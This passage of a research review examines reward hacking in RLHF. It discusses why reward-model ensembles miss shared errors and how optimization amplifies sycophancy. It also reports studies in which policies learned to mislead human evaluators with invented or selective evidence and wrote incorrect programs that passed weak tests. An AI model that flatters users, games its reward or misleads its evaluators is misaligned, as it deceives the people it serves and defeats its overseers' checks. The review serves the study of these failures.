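With larger reward models, the T5 evaluator's scores for the pretrain ensembles' policies did not fall. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was checking, so Eisenstein's team also used PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from the SFT policy. The T5 evaluator had apparently missed some of this because it shared errors with the smaller reward models.

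### Habits that the ensemble didn't remove

To see what the remaining exploitation looked like, the researchers compared a policy trained against a pretrain ensemble's mean score with policies trained against each member alone. Averaging should have weakened any unwanted behavior caused by an error specific to one reward model. They describe five behaviors that persisted despite averaging, all with 770-million-parameter reward models.

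The assistant policy learned to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's answers under the ensemble and under three of its five members. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the post, and the longest stretch of text they shared with it also doubled. The policy rewarded for faithful news summaries wrote shorter ones and avoided numerical errors by leaving out numbers.

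The preference data explains some of this. People slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer and copied more, and optimization turned both preferences into large changes. Lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers. Perhaps the reward models had learned to reward something that often comes with a list, such as an appearance of thoroughness. The bias toward lists may also have come from pretraining, since all five pretraining runs used the same web corpus.

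The evidence that the members agreed is indirect for most of these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues infer agreement from the policies, which developed similar habits whichever reward model they trained against, and don't report how much the members' scores varied on the resulting responses. The inference is strong for the two kinds of summary, where every member's policy moved in the same direction, but weaker for lists, where two members' policies did not reach the 50% level. A list can also be a good answer, and the researchers don't score lists separately to show that the reward models overrated them. The agreement is directly visible in one example, where all the members gave a high score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

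Their explanation is that the ensemble members extrapolate in similar ways. Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where small changes would reverse a prediction, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization pushes responses away from that boundary, in a direction that all the reward models have learned to favour.

This can defeat a penalty even when disagreement grows. Suppose five reward models score a summary purely by length, at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per hundred characters. A 100-character summary gets a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and a 1,000-character summary gets a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Disagreement grows tenfold, but so does the mean minus the standard deviation, from 0.86 to 8.6, so the longer summary still scores much higher. UWO subtracts a variance, which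 grows faster than the mean, but with λ = 0.5 its score keeps rising until the summary is 5,000 characters long.

These habits are not evidence against the off-support account, which attributes reward models' errors to responses unlike those in the data. The optimized Reddit summaries fit that description because they were much longer than both the preferred and the rejected summaries in the data. The habits are evidence against using disagreement among reward models to measure how far a response is from the data. Dai and colleagues also warn that every member of an ensemble may make the same mistakes on unsupported responses.

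The lists fit the account less well. The reward models were trained on half of a set of 44,000 comparisons, so they must have processed about 3,500 answers formatted as lists. A single list is therefore not unusual, although a policy that writes lists half the time differs from the data as a whole.

### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

The split that Afrin and Shihab make between a shared error c and individual errors u_i also explains this failure. If q is a response's true quality, member i of the ensemble gives it the score

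r_i = q + c + u_i

The ensemble's mean score is R = q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. A member's distance from the mean is then

r_i − R = (q + c + u_i) − (q + c + ū) = u_i − ū

Both q and c cancel. Disagreement is the average of the squares of these distances, so the size of the shared error doesn't affect it.

The proof that no other calculation on the scores can reveal c is also short. Take any number h, which may differ from response to response as long as it averages zero over the possible responses. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

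r_i = (q + h) + (c − h) + u_i

The same scores can result from different shared errors, so the scores alone can't reveal how large the shared error is. If five retrained reward models all give 2 points to an answer that says to cook an egg for twenty minutes, the answer may be good and worth 2 points, or bad and worth −1 with a shared error of 3. Telling these cases apart requires either information from outside the ensemble, such as the correct cooking time, or an assumption about what the errors look like.

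The same model shows what low disagreement can mean for an ensemble as a whole. Suppose five reward models each have an error variance of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Then the shared error has variance ρ, each individual error has variance 1 − ρ, and the formulas from earlier become

variance of the mean's error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/5

expected disagreement = (4/5) · (1 − ρ)

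| | ρ = 0.65 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean's error | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Bound on the selected response's error, best of 32 | 2.23 | 1.18 |

The ensemble that disagrees less is the riskier one. The two variances always add up to 1, so when individual accuracy is fixed, any reduction in disagreement raises the mean's error variance by the same amount. But reward models can also disagree less because they have all become more accurate, and we can't tell from low disagreement alone which has happened.

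The last row of the table bounds how far the selected response's mean score exceeds its true quality, on average. If v is the variance of the mean's error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average of the largest of n errors is at most

(log n)/t + t·v/2 for any positive t

Setting t = √(2·log n / v) minimizes this and gives a bound of √(2v·log n). The bound is quite loose. If true quality is also normally distributed with variance 1, the selected response's average error is about 1.1 with the correlated ensemble and 0.4 with the uncorrelated one. The correlated ensemble's error is then almost three times as large, which is a bigger ratio than the one between the bounds.

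Uncertainty penalties are meant to compare responses within one ensemble, but they fail there too if all the errors are normally distributed. The spread of a normal sample is statistically independent of its average, so the ensemble's disagreement about a response carries no information about whether its mean score is too high. Subtracting that disagreement from the mean would only add noise to the choice of response. The penalty can still catch the occasional huge mistake by one or two members, but optimization can raise the score without such mistakes if it can exploit c.

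### How many reward models an ensemble is worth

The cost of correlation is easier to grasp as an effective size, which is the number of independent reward models whose average would be equally accurate. For k members with equal error variances it is

effective size = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Five members with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and adding more members with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.65, or about 1.5.

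Afrin and Shihab estimated this for real reward models on 200 test prompts, with up to 32 responses per prompt from each of two small language models. A group of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral, had an effective size of about 1.5. Pairs of DeBERTa models had an effective size of only 1.1 to 1.2. Using all four instead of one DeBERTa model reduced the overstatement in the selected response's score by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but it reduced the shortfall in quality from the best available response by only 10% and 16%. These comparisons also changed which reward models were used, so they don't isolate the effect of having more of them.

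The estimate of 1.5 may also be too low. The audit calculated each member's error by subtracting the score of another reward model, based on Llama, which stood in for the response's true quality. Any noise in that score is therefore indistinguishable from an error shared by all four members. For one of the generators, the members' average error variance was about 1.70 and the variance of their mean's error was 1.09, which gives an effective size of 1.56. If noise in the Llama-based score contributed 0.5 to both variances, the real figures would be 1.20 and 0.59, and the effective size would be 2.0.

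This worry is plausible. In a related test, the scores of a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model correlated at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab show that two measures can cancel the contamination if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, which is unlikely for two reward models trained on similar data.

Grade-school maths avoids the problem because the correct answers are known. The comparison of selection rules described earlier used 320 such questions, 200 of them for tuning the rules and checking the error estimates. On the other 120, the plain mean selected 12 correct answers, while the lowest score, the penalized mean and a weighted mean that accounted for the correlations each selected 13. A more elaborate method designed to model shared errors selected 11, and the best single reward model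 selected 9.

None of the rules was clearly better than the plain mean. For the rules that found 13, the 95% interval ran from 1.7 points worse than the mean to 4.2 points better, so the comparison could have missed a useful improvement. Averaging raised accuracy and also reduced how much the selected answers were overrated.

Guaranteeing a limit on the shared error was harder still. With 80 maths problems, the statistical margin was so wide that the guaranteed limit ruled nothing out. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of responses.

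### Correlated errors in other language models

Reward models start as language models, so if language models' mistakes are correlated, reward models' mistakes may be too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

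Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If this trend holds for reward models, better base models will lead to fewer errors, but an ensemble will fail to detect a larger share of them.

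Both studies also found that shared errors bias model judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-form answers from 39 others. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge was more generous to models whose mistakes resembled its own. A policy and its reward model often come from the same family, so the policy's ordinary misconceptions could score well before it has learned to exploit anything, and optimization would easily find them.

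Random choice is a rather low baseline for these comparisons. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and an error in the answer key makes every competent model "wrong" in the same way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its study of Fermi estimates (rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities). Errors correlated at 0.59 between different small models, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest. The correlation could have come from similar training text, the way the questions were written, or mistakes in the reference answers.

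*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closest to testing a reward-model ensemble. Kohli asked nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose the better of two responses in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, and their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

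| | Members | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models from three families (Afrin and Shihab) | 4 | about 0.54 | 1.5 |
| Judges on response pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Judges on sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Fermi estimates, each from a different model (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

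For the sentence pairs in the third row, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Across four datasets, the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have had. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

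Disagreement still predicted errors. When the judges were not unanimous, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, four times as often as when they were. About 90% of the panel's errors were on pairs where at least one judge dissented, so a developer who sent every disputed pair to a human would catch most mistakes in an ordinary sample. But if disputed responses lose points, optimization will shift the sample towards undisputed ones, including the 9% or so on which every judge is wrong.

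Kohli didn't test this, because nothing in the study was optimized against the judges. Many of the sentence pairs are also ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings that most people didn't share. The effective size was somewhat higher, at 2.7, on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

### How far diversity helps

One objection is that these ensembles weren't diverse enough. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving suspected in 2022 that sharing one pretrained model limited their ensembles, and the gains from using different pretraining runs support that suspicion. Those five runs used the same architecture and corpus, so there should be room for more variety.

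*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token responses of different reward models and found systematic differences in values between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same amount and source of preference data. This supports mixing base models in an ensemble, because a bias that comes from Llama should show up as disagreement with the Gemma-based models. It also suggests that an ensemble built entirely on Llama would share Llama's biases however many fine-tuning seeds it used.

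*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that optimizing the average of n reward models approaches the result of optimizing the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the average score over all possible reward models equals the true reward for every response, which means that c is zero. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work. If c is not zero, the ensemble's mean score approaches q + c as members are added. In the example with a correlation of 0.65, infinitely many members would reduce the mean's error variance only from 0.72 to 0.65.

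Using models from different developers seems to reduce the correlation between their errors less than one might hope. In Kohli's sentence test, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the ensemble's effective size to 1.9 independent judges. If developers could halve the average correlation, that would be a real improvement, but nine judges would still be equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

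Variety among the reward models also helps less when there is an easy way to cheat. When the task was to summarise news faithfully, Eisenstein's team found that ensembles gave only small gains and that using different pretraining runs made little difference. They suspect that every reward model gave high scores to the same simple strategy, writing very little. Different pretraining also can't be expected to correct mistakes in the preference labels if every member learns from the same labels.

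In the maths experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the policy trained on the average verdict of models from four developers, and its accuracy ended up falling. It had found reasoning templates that most of the four models accepted even when the answer was wrong. When the policy trained on its own verdicts alone, it learned to repeat its final answer and insist that this was the only logical conclusion. Using a variety of models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy.

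Showing the judge the correct answer in 1% of its evaluations did largely prevent it, at least when the policy was its own judge. Late in training, accuracy fell only slightly with 1% and stayed stable with 10%. This fits the proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because the correct answers didn't come from the scores.

Such a small share may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability that the answer was correct. Suppose a persuasive template usually raises this probability from 0.90 to 0.99, adding about 0.095 points to the reward. If the judge has the right answer and the probability drops to 0.0001, the policy loses about 9 points. If this happens in one evaluation in a hundred, the losses nearly cancel the gains. For tasks without an answer key, a developer would need a different source of outside information, such as fresh human judgments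 of the policy's latest responses.

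## The view that exploitation happens on ordinary, well-covered responses

The main objection to the off-support account is that a reward model can also be wrong about kinds of responses that people have labelled thousands of times. If raters reward something other than quality, or if the model can't represent the difference between a good answer and a bad one, more labels won't correct the score. The policy could then get worse without writing anything unusual.

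### Bias that survives any amount of data

Suppose people rate one kind of flattering answer half a point above its true quality on average, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of n ratings then has a sampling uncertainty of 1/√n points.

| Ratings | Sampling uncertainty | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

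Five reward models, each fitted to its own 10,000 ratings, would typically differ by about 0.01 and would all be wrong by about 0.5. To cover the error, a lower confidence bound would need a margin of 50 times the uncertainty, or 500 times with a million ratings per model. Collecting more data therefore makes an uncertainty penalty less useful against this error.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for comparisons. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users who are wrong. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately and the data is unlimited, the average score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses equals

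average of log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the chance that raters prefer a given agreeing response to a given correcting one. If P is always 62%, the agreeing responses lead by half a point, and no further data will shrink that lead.

The average is over log-odds, so rare but lopsided comparisons count heavily. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time in 90% of pairs and 1% of the time in the other 10%. They win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average score is slightly lower than that of the correcting responses. Knowing which responses raters usually prefer is therefore not enough to predict what the reward model will reward.

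Optimization can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Suppose half of the SFT policy's responses agree with the user and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The ideal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/β). With β = 1, the share of agreeing responses rises from 50% to 62%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 99.3%.

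The second policy agrees with almost every false belief, but it is only 0.65 nats from the SFT policy, about as far as best-of-4. No response is even twice as likely as it was under the SFT policy. If the SFT policy also generated the responses in the preference data, about half of the labelled responses to such prompts agreed with the false belief, so there is little reason to expect a measure of distance or uncertainty to flag responses that do.

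The example depends on the SFT policy already agreeing often. If only one response in a thousand agreed, the same optimization would raise the share to 13%, making each agreeing response about 130 times as likely. The preference data would then contain few such responses, which is closer to the off-support account. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimization has almost nothing to amplify if the policy almost never defers to the user.

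The other source of persistent error is the model itself. If an answer recommending six minutes for a soft-boiled egg has the same features as one recommending twenty, a reward model of the kind Liu and colleagues describe will score them equally whatever its weights, even if every rater prefers six minutes. A formula like AdvPO's will also assign no extra uncertainty to the worse answer.

Optimization doesn't favor a wrong answer that scores the same as a right one, though. It exploits the blind spot only when wrong answers more often have a feature the model rewards, such as a warmer tone.

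### Best-of-n as a test

Best-of-n only selects among responses that the SFT policy could already write, so it is a cleaner test of this view than reinforcement learning. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, that policy also wrote the preference data. Yet with a quarter of the labels flipped, the gold score peaked and then fell as the number of candidates per prompt increased to 12,500.

Defenders of the off-support account can reply that the reward models had little training data at the high scores from which best-of-n selects. The models trained on 46,000 pairs, or 92,000 responses, and only about seven of those would have ranked as high for their own prompts as the best of 12,500 does. About two of the seven would have come from pairs with flipped labels.

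The effect of label noise gives this reply some support. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe in best-of-n without flipped labels, at least up to the largest n they could run. Flipping labels doesn't change which responses the data covers, so coverage alone can't explain the difference. But random flips don't create a lasting bias, because a response with the higher gold score still wins 75% of its comparisons, and enough data would recover the correct order. Random noise does the most damage where there are few labels to average it out.

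WCO and UWO also worked against this fall where mean optimization failed, which suggests that the ensemble's members disagreed about at least some of the winning responses. This is an inference, because the paper tracks disagreement only during PPO. Still, these results fit errors from thin, noisy data better than a bias that every reward model learns.

Even if this reply is right, the problem still lies among the highest-scoring responses that the policy could always have written. A filter that blocks only responses the SFT policy could not have produced would therefore do nothing. The natural remedy would be to collect more labels for high-scoring responses.

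A rare score also doesn't make a response unusual in any other way. If a reward model assigned scores at random, the best of 12,500 responses would still have a one-in-12,500 score but would otherwise be ordinary. The count of seven measures how few training responses reached such scores, not how far the winners lie from the rest of the data. To show that the winners are unusual, researchers would have to measure that distance without using the score.

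The gold-reward setup leaves out raters who consistently reward the wrong thing, so evidence about them has to come from human preferences.

### Raters who reward agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied example. The sycophancy studies discussed here can show that preference labels and reward models favour some bad responses, but not that an out-of-distribution detector would have missed those responses. None of the studies measured a reward model's uncertainty about sycophantic responses or how far those responses were from its preference data.

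In the classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A simple statistical model predicted the human choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

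This is a bias in the labels themselves, so a reward model could learn it without any change in the distribution of responses. Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic trained Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer above a short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

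The sycophantic answers behind these figures were heavily optimized rather than ordinary. The researchers told a model to write sycophantically, then used a related reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. The short corrections were written by people and offered no explanation, so some of the 95% probably reflects a preference for fuller answers.

In another experiment, they began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic responses. It could evidently represent at least part of the difference between agreement and truth, but its ordinary scores gave that difference too little weight.

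Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-32 selection with the ordinary Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds measured. During reinforcement learning, two kinds increased, including one that best-of-32 had reduced. Other preferences the reward model has learned may outweigh its bias towards agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor sycophantic responses. For questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-n with a separate policy. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and fell on the others.

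This is probably the most direct evidence here that optimization exploits an error present from the start, because averages over unselected responses predicted the direction of optimization's effect. But the agreeing and correcting responses were generated with different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored one set higher for its encouraging style. The responses also came from different models than those used to generate the reward models' preference data, so nobody knows how well that data covered them.

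The three reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favoured agreement on similar shares of prompts. This doesn't show that they share an error, because each could favour agreement on 35% of prompts but rarely on the same ones. An ensemble would then catch many of the mistakes.

### How strong the bias is

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than is usually assumed. They note that agreeing with a user is often correct, and they used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

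| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from users who compare two chatbots, and Community Alignment collects judgments from people in five countries. In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Anthropic's raters rewarded agreement much more when the factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which is roughly what good raters should do.

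The Chatbot Arena votes are a clearer case of bias in the labels. Users there strongly preferred responses that endorsed invalid moral claims, but the two responses usually come from different chatbots, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways. This preference loosely fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in a rater's state also bias the labels, and that reward models can learn this bias and optimization can amplify it.

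A reward model could learn to favor sycophancy even from accurate labels. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, the agreeing response is usually better, and the model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train reward models to test it. Agreeing responses would be common in the data, but agreement with a false claim might be rare, so whether the data covers a sycophantic response would depend on whether the measure of distance accounts for the claim's truth.

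The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began rolling back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

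A shortage of feedback seems an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though neither account gives the number of ratings used in training. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, which outweighed some expert testers' doubts. If the reward had failed only because the new responses were unfamiliar, those users should have been more likely to object.

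The case is still weak evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update combined several changes. OpenAI also did not mention the reward models' uncertainty, or how far the new responses were from those models' training data, in either statement.

### Raters who are misled

Sycophancy exploits what people like to hear, but raters can also approve a wrong answer because they can't find the mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In a second task, another model wrote programs, and programmers had ten minutes to test each one.

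The table shows how often people accepted a wrong response as correct.

| Reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval of the responses rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, while the share of correct responses barely changed. The policy had learned to cite invented or selective evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The evaluators put in no less effort than before, as they still used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

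These results undermine the proposal to have people label the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on those labels. After the policy was trained on the Chatbot Arena reward, people given three minutes accepted 70% of its wrong answers. Labels collected under those conditions would mostly confirm the reward model's mistake, and collecting more of them would make the model more confident in it.

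The study can't show that the exploitative responses were well covered. The reward models for the reading questions were trained on responses from people and other models, so the policy's arguments may have been unlike those in the training data. Wen and colleagues didn't measure the reward models' uncertainty or how far the new arguments were from that data.

In the programming experiment, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, so there was no learned reward model and no preference data for the programs to differ from. The policy still learned to write incorrect programs that passed both those tests and the three to five tests that evaluators wrote on their own. Exploitation requires only a difference between what the reward measures and what developers want, and distribution shift is one of several possible causes of that difference.

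Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the policy's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their policy. They tested the policy's internal activity, so a reward model's might still have distinguished the wrong programs from correct ones.

### How a mild bias could become extreme

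Defenders of the off-support account can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a mild bias on ordinary responses may only set the direction of optimization, with most of the damage coming later, once the policy produces responses far from the training data.

Suppose labelled answers contain between zero and two compliments, and the reward model learns from raters' choices to add 0.25 points for each one, although compliments have no real value. It then overrates the labelled answers by at most 0.5 points. If optimization produces answers with twenty compliments, the error grows to 5 points, and 4.5 of those points come from compliments beyond the range in the labelled data. Raters never judged such answers and might have strongly disliked them.

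The lists, padding and copied text found in earlier experiments could have developed this way. Agreement with a false statement has less room to grow, because a response that already says "yes" to a wrong answer can add flattery but can't agree much more. A policy can therefore exploit the bias toward agreement fully by giving familiar responses more often.

If the reply is right, exploitation should look different at different stages of training:

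| | Early training | Late training |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | Ordinary flattering answers become more common | Answers become more flattering than any in the data |
| Distance from the preference data | No greater than for other labelled responses | Rises with the error |
| Ensemble disagreement | Low | Higher, unless the members extrapolate alike |
| Fresh human labels | Repeat the bias | Correct it, if raters can recognize the excess |

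An out-of-distribution detector would then flag nothing early in training but become useful later. Stopping training early would avoid the extremes but wouldn't remove the original bias. If the off-support account is wrong about a case, response quality should keep falling while the responses stay close to the reward model's training data.

The existing evidence doesn't show which of these patterns holds. Coste and colleagues recorded growing ensemble variance during PPO, which fits the reply, but their experiment had no biased raters, so it can't show how a human bias develops.

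Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a judge's bias affected models during training. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model with a judge instructed to favour it and another with a judge instructed to favour its opposite. The difference in how often the two copies wrongly agreed with users averaged 0.34 percentage points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000.

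The increase was steady, with no sudden jump that might indicate a shift to unfamiliar responses. But the measure counts responses that wrongly agree, so it would barely change if mild agreement became extravagant praise. The judges followed written instructions, so distance from preference data doesn't apply to them. When the researchers chose values at random, the differences went in both directions, so the result shows that a judge can pass on this bias but not how often judges do.

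Late training can also differ from early training without any new kind of response. Shapira and colleagues prove that average scores determine the effect of weak optimization, while a few very high scores can dominate under strong optimization. Suppose half of the SFT policy's responses agree with the user and score 1. The other half correct the user, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% score 3. The ideal policy agrees 58% of the time with β = 1 but only 26% with β = 0.5, because the few high-scoring corrections get more weight.

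Stronger optimization happens to help in this example, but it would do harm if the agreeing and correcting responses swapped scores, even with a reward model that looked safe on average. The average depends on common responses, which can be measured well from the data, while the few high scores depend on rare ones. Errors on common responses could therefore drive exploitation early in optimization and errors on rare ones could drive it later, even though the policy never leaves its original support.

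Researchers could test this by saving responses throughout training, recording each one's true quality, and measuring its distance from the preference data using a metric chosen beforehand. They could then calculate how much of the gap between reward and quality came from responses no farther from that data than ordinary labelled ones. The studies of sycophancy and misled raters did not calculate this at any stage of training.

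## Whether the warning signs pick out bad responses, and what that says about the cause

Disagreement, estimated uncertainty and distance from the preference data all tend to rise while a policy overoptimizes. But a filter acts on single responses, so it works only if the responses with the highest readings are the ones whose scores are most wrong. The off-support account similarly depends on bad responses being farther from the preference data than good ones. If good responses move just as far, distance alone doesn't explain why the bad ones score too high.

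### Uncertainty and error, response by response

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested the link directly, a year before Coste and colleagues used ensembles against overoptimization. Gleave and Irving started from small language models (117 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and trained them as reward models on about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each ensemble member had a new final layer and trained on its own random half of the data.

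They first tried active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one the ensemble disagreed on most, until it had 4,096 labels. If disagreement shows where the models have too little data, training on these labels should improve accuracy more than training on labels for randomly chosen comparisons. The resulting reward models were no more accurate, and two other selection rules did no better.

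That failure is weaker evidence against disagreement than it seems. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used pictures that several people had each labelled, so they could calculate exactly how far each prediction fell short of the best possible one. They then used this shortfall to choose which pictures to label next. With one label per training image, this did worse than random choice on six of seven datasets, though it helped on another dataset of people's apparent ages. Even knowing a model's errors exactly can be a poor guide to what to label next, because correcting a mistake on an unusual input may not improve other predictions.

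Gleave and Irving suspected that something like this might explain their result, so they also measured error directly. They trained an "oracle" on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on fewer comparisons, with labels drawn from the oracle's predictions. For each test comparison, they recorded the ensemble's disagreement and its error, meaning the KL divergence between its probabilities and the oracle's. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

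A correlation of 0.36 makes disagreement a weak guide to error. If disagreement and error follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, then of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time. The tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement would contain only about a quarter of the tenth with the largest errors. Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of ensemble members might be enough. Adding members makes the estimate of disagreement more precise, but disagreement still can't reveal errors that all the members share.

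The same ensembles were well calibrated, meaning they were right on about 70% of the pairs where they were 70% confident. Calibration is much easier to achieve than confidence that separates right judgments from wrong ones. A reward model that was 65% confident on every pair and right on 65% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify the pairs it got wrong.

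*RewardUQ* compares newer methods on reward models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the paper's main measure, a method scores well if it is confident about pairs it ranks correctly and unconfident about pairs it ranks wrongly. No method was best in every test. The most successful one overall resembles AdvPO's U, but builds its matrix from the differences between the two responses in each pair, which is closer to what a model can learn from comparisons. It still scored worse than an ensemble of small output heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

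None of this evidence involved a policy trained to raise the score. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out such a policy to judge the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning, and Gleave and Irving used summaries from an existing dataset. Few studies report correlations across single responses from a policy. Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between disagreement and gold score, but their policy had not yet been optimized. Zhang and colleagues could have calculated a correlation from the responses they saved during PPO, but they report averages and not the relationship among responses from the same stage of training.

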